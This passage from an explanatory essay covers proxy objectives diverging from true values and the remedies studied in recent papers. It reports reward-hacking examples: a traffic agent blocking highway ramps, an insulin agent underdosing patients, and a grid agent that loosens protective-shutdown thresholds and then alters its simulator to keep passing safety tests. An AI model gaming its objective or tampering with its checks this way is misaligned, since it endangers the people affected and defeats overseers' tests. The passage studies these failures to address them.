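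Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also start from a trusted policy. They require the proxy to correlate with the value in the situations this policy leads to, and penalise an agent for making rare situations common. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys when people drive normally. An agent that maximises average speed blocks the highway ramps, so traffic on the highway flows freely while other cars wait indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the penalty discourages it.

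The method comes with a lower bound on the gain in V. If r is the correlation under the trusted policy, and gains are in standard deviations under that policy, then

gain in V ≥ (1/r) × (gain in P − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

Here χ² measures how far the agent's situations differ from the usual ones. Suppose r is 0.8 and the agent raises P by 1. If χ² is 1, V must rise by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, V could fall by as much as 0.25. The bound does not apply if the agent enters situations that never occur under the trusted policy.

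The table gives the true reward in three of their five simulations, where higher is better. The insulin and traffic figures are in thousands.

| | Insulin control | Traffic | Pandemic policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted policy | −72.6 | −2.28 | −12.26 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −599.0 | −57.38 | −29.57 |
| Proxy with the best penalty | −47.6 | −1.15 | −10.24 |
| Training on the true reward | −43.4 | −0.93 | −2.65 |

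In the insulin simulation, the proxy put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. With the best penalty, the agent achieved about 86% of the improvement that training on the true reward produced. In the pandemic simulation it achieved only about 21%, perhaps because the proxy left out the political damage restrictions cause, and the agent can't learn how large that damage is by staying close to a trusted policy.

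The comparison also shows why the penalty should apply to situations as well as actions. Giving slightly less insulin each time is a small change in behaviour, but it can eventually take a patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. When Laidlaw and colleagues penalised only unusual actions, the insulin agent did no better than the trusted policy.

These results are somewhat optimistic, because they use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which nobody would know in practice. Liu and colleagues avoid this by training an agent to do well under the worst true reward that fits the assumed correlation. For the example with r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, their formula raises the guaranteed gain from 0.5 to 0.8. In their experiments, the method had competitive true rewards and did better than Laidlaw and colleagues' in the worst case, which is unsurprising because it optimises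 for the worst case. Someone still has to guess the correlation, and an overestimate would make the agent rely too much on the proxy.

Holding back from maximising a proxy becomes more important as agents become more capable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed score for outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless the score contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. In the paper's example, an agent that manages software for an electricity grid has to reduce outages and pass safety tests in a simulator. It loosens the thresholds for protective shutdown of equipment, then alters the simulator so that it still passes the tests.

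A theorem shows that limiting the agent by the right amount can produce better results than having no informed agent at all, but it doesn't show how to find that amount. A limited agent also stays close to familiar behaviour, so it is unlikely to discover a cure that no doctor would have tried.

### Keeping the measure open to argument

None of these methods helps much when people disagree about what a measure should include. Van der Weide and colleagues connect measures to values through rules that people can challenge. A health service using their model might argue:

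1. Programme B's patients took more steps than programme A's.
2. More steps tend to mean better health.
3. So programme B is better for health.

Someone who also values health could object to this argument in three ways. They could deny that the patients took more steps, because some of them shook their wristbands. If that's right, the health service needs a more accurate step count. They could argue for the opposite conclusion because B's patients had more falls. If that's right, the service needs to measure falls too. Or they could accept the rule but point out an exception, such as that extra steps are bad for patients with damaged knees. If that's right, the service needs a different measure for some patients.

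When valid arguments conflict in the model, the person's priorities determine which ones win. In the paper's example, a buyer is choosing between a house in the centre, which is more fun, and staying put, which is cheaper and quieter. If the buyer ranks cost first, then fun, then comfort, the model recommends staying. If fun came first, it would recommend moving. Two people could therefore agree on every measurement and every rule and still reach different decisions because their priorities differ.

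People can also argue about how much is enough. The buyer is satisfied with the 60 square metres of their current home, so they set a goal of at least 60 instead of looking for the largest house available. Someone could object that this goal is too easy, and the paper leaves open how to justify calling a level satisfactory. But such a goal does limit how far the buyer optimises for the proxy, floor area, because they need no more of it once a house has 60 square metres.

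Van der Weide and colleagues illustrate the model with the house example but do not test whether it helps people make better decisions. Arguing and designing a measure together both take time, and people who are confident or well paid to argue may win more often than they should.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

Which remedy to use depends on why the proxy differs from the value.

| Cause | Remedies that help | What remains |
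| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | Corrected estimates, averaging several measures, rechecking the leading options | Mistakes between options that are close in value |
| Omission | Measuring the missing part, caution in new situations, staying close to a trusted policy | Parts of the value that nobody has noticed |
| Strategic response | Weaker incentives, measures that are hard to fake together, checks | New ways to raise the score |
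| Disagreement about the value | Argument, joint design of the measure | Different priorities |

The wrong remedy can make matters worse. If a clinic's health measure omits hearing, averaging more mobility tests will make the clinic more confident in a score that still leaves out deafness. Following a trusted policy won't help either if the trusted clinics have always neglected hearing. Someone has to notice the omission, and a patient who can challenge the measure may be more likely to do so than a statistician with more of the same data.

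People can start gaming a measure again after each attempt to fix it, a pattern called the proxy treadmill. For example, if a health service adds a walking test, clinics may start coaching their patients for it.

None of these remedies resolves a disagreement about how much each part of a value matters. If a health service can treat only the less healthy of Ann and Bob, it has to choose how much weight to give each part of health or let someone else choose.
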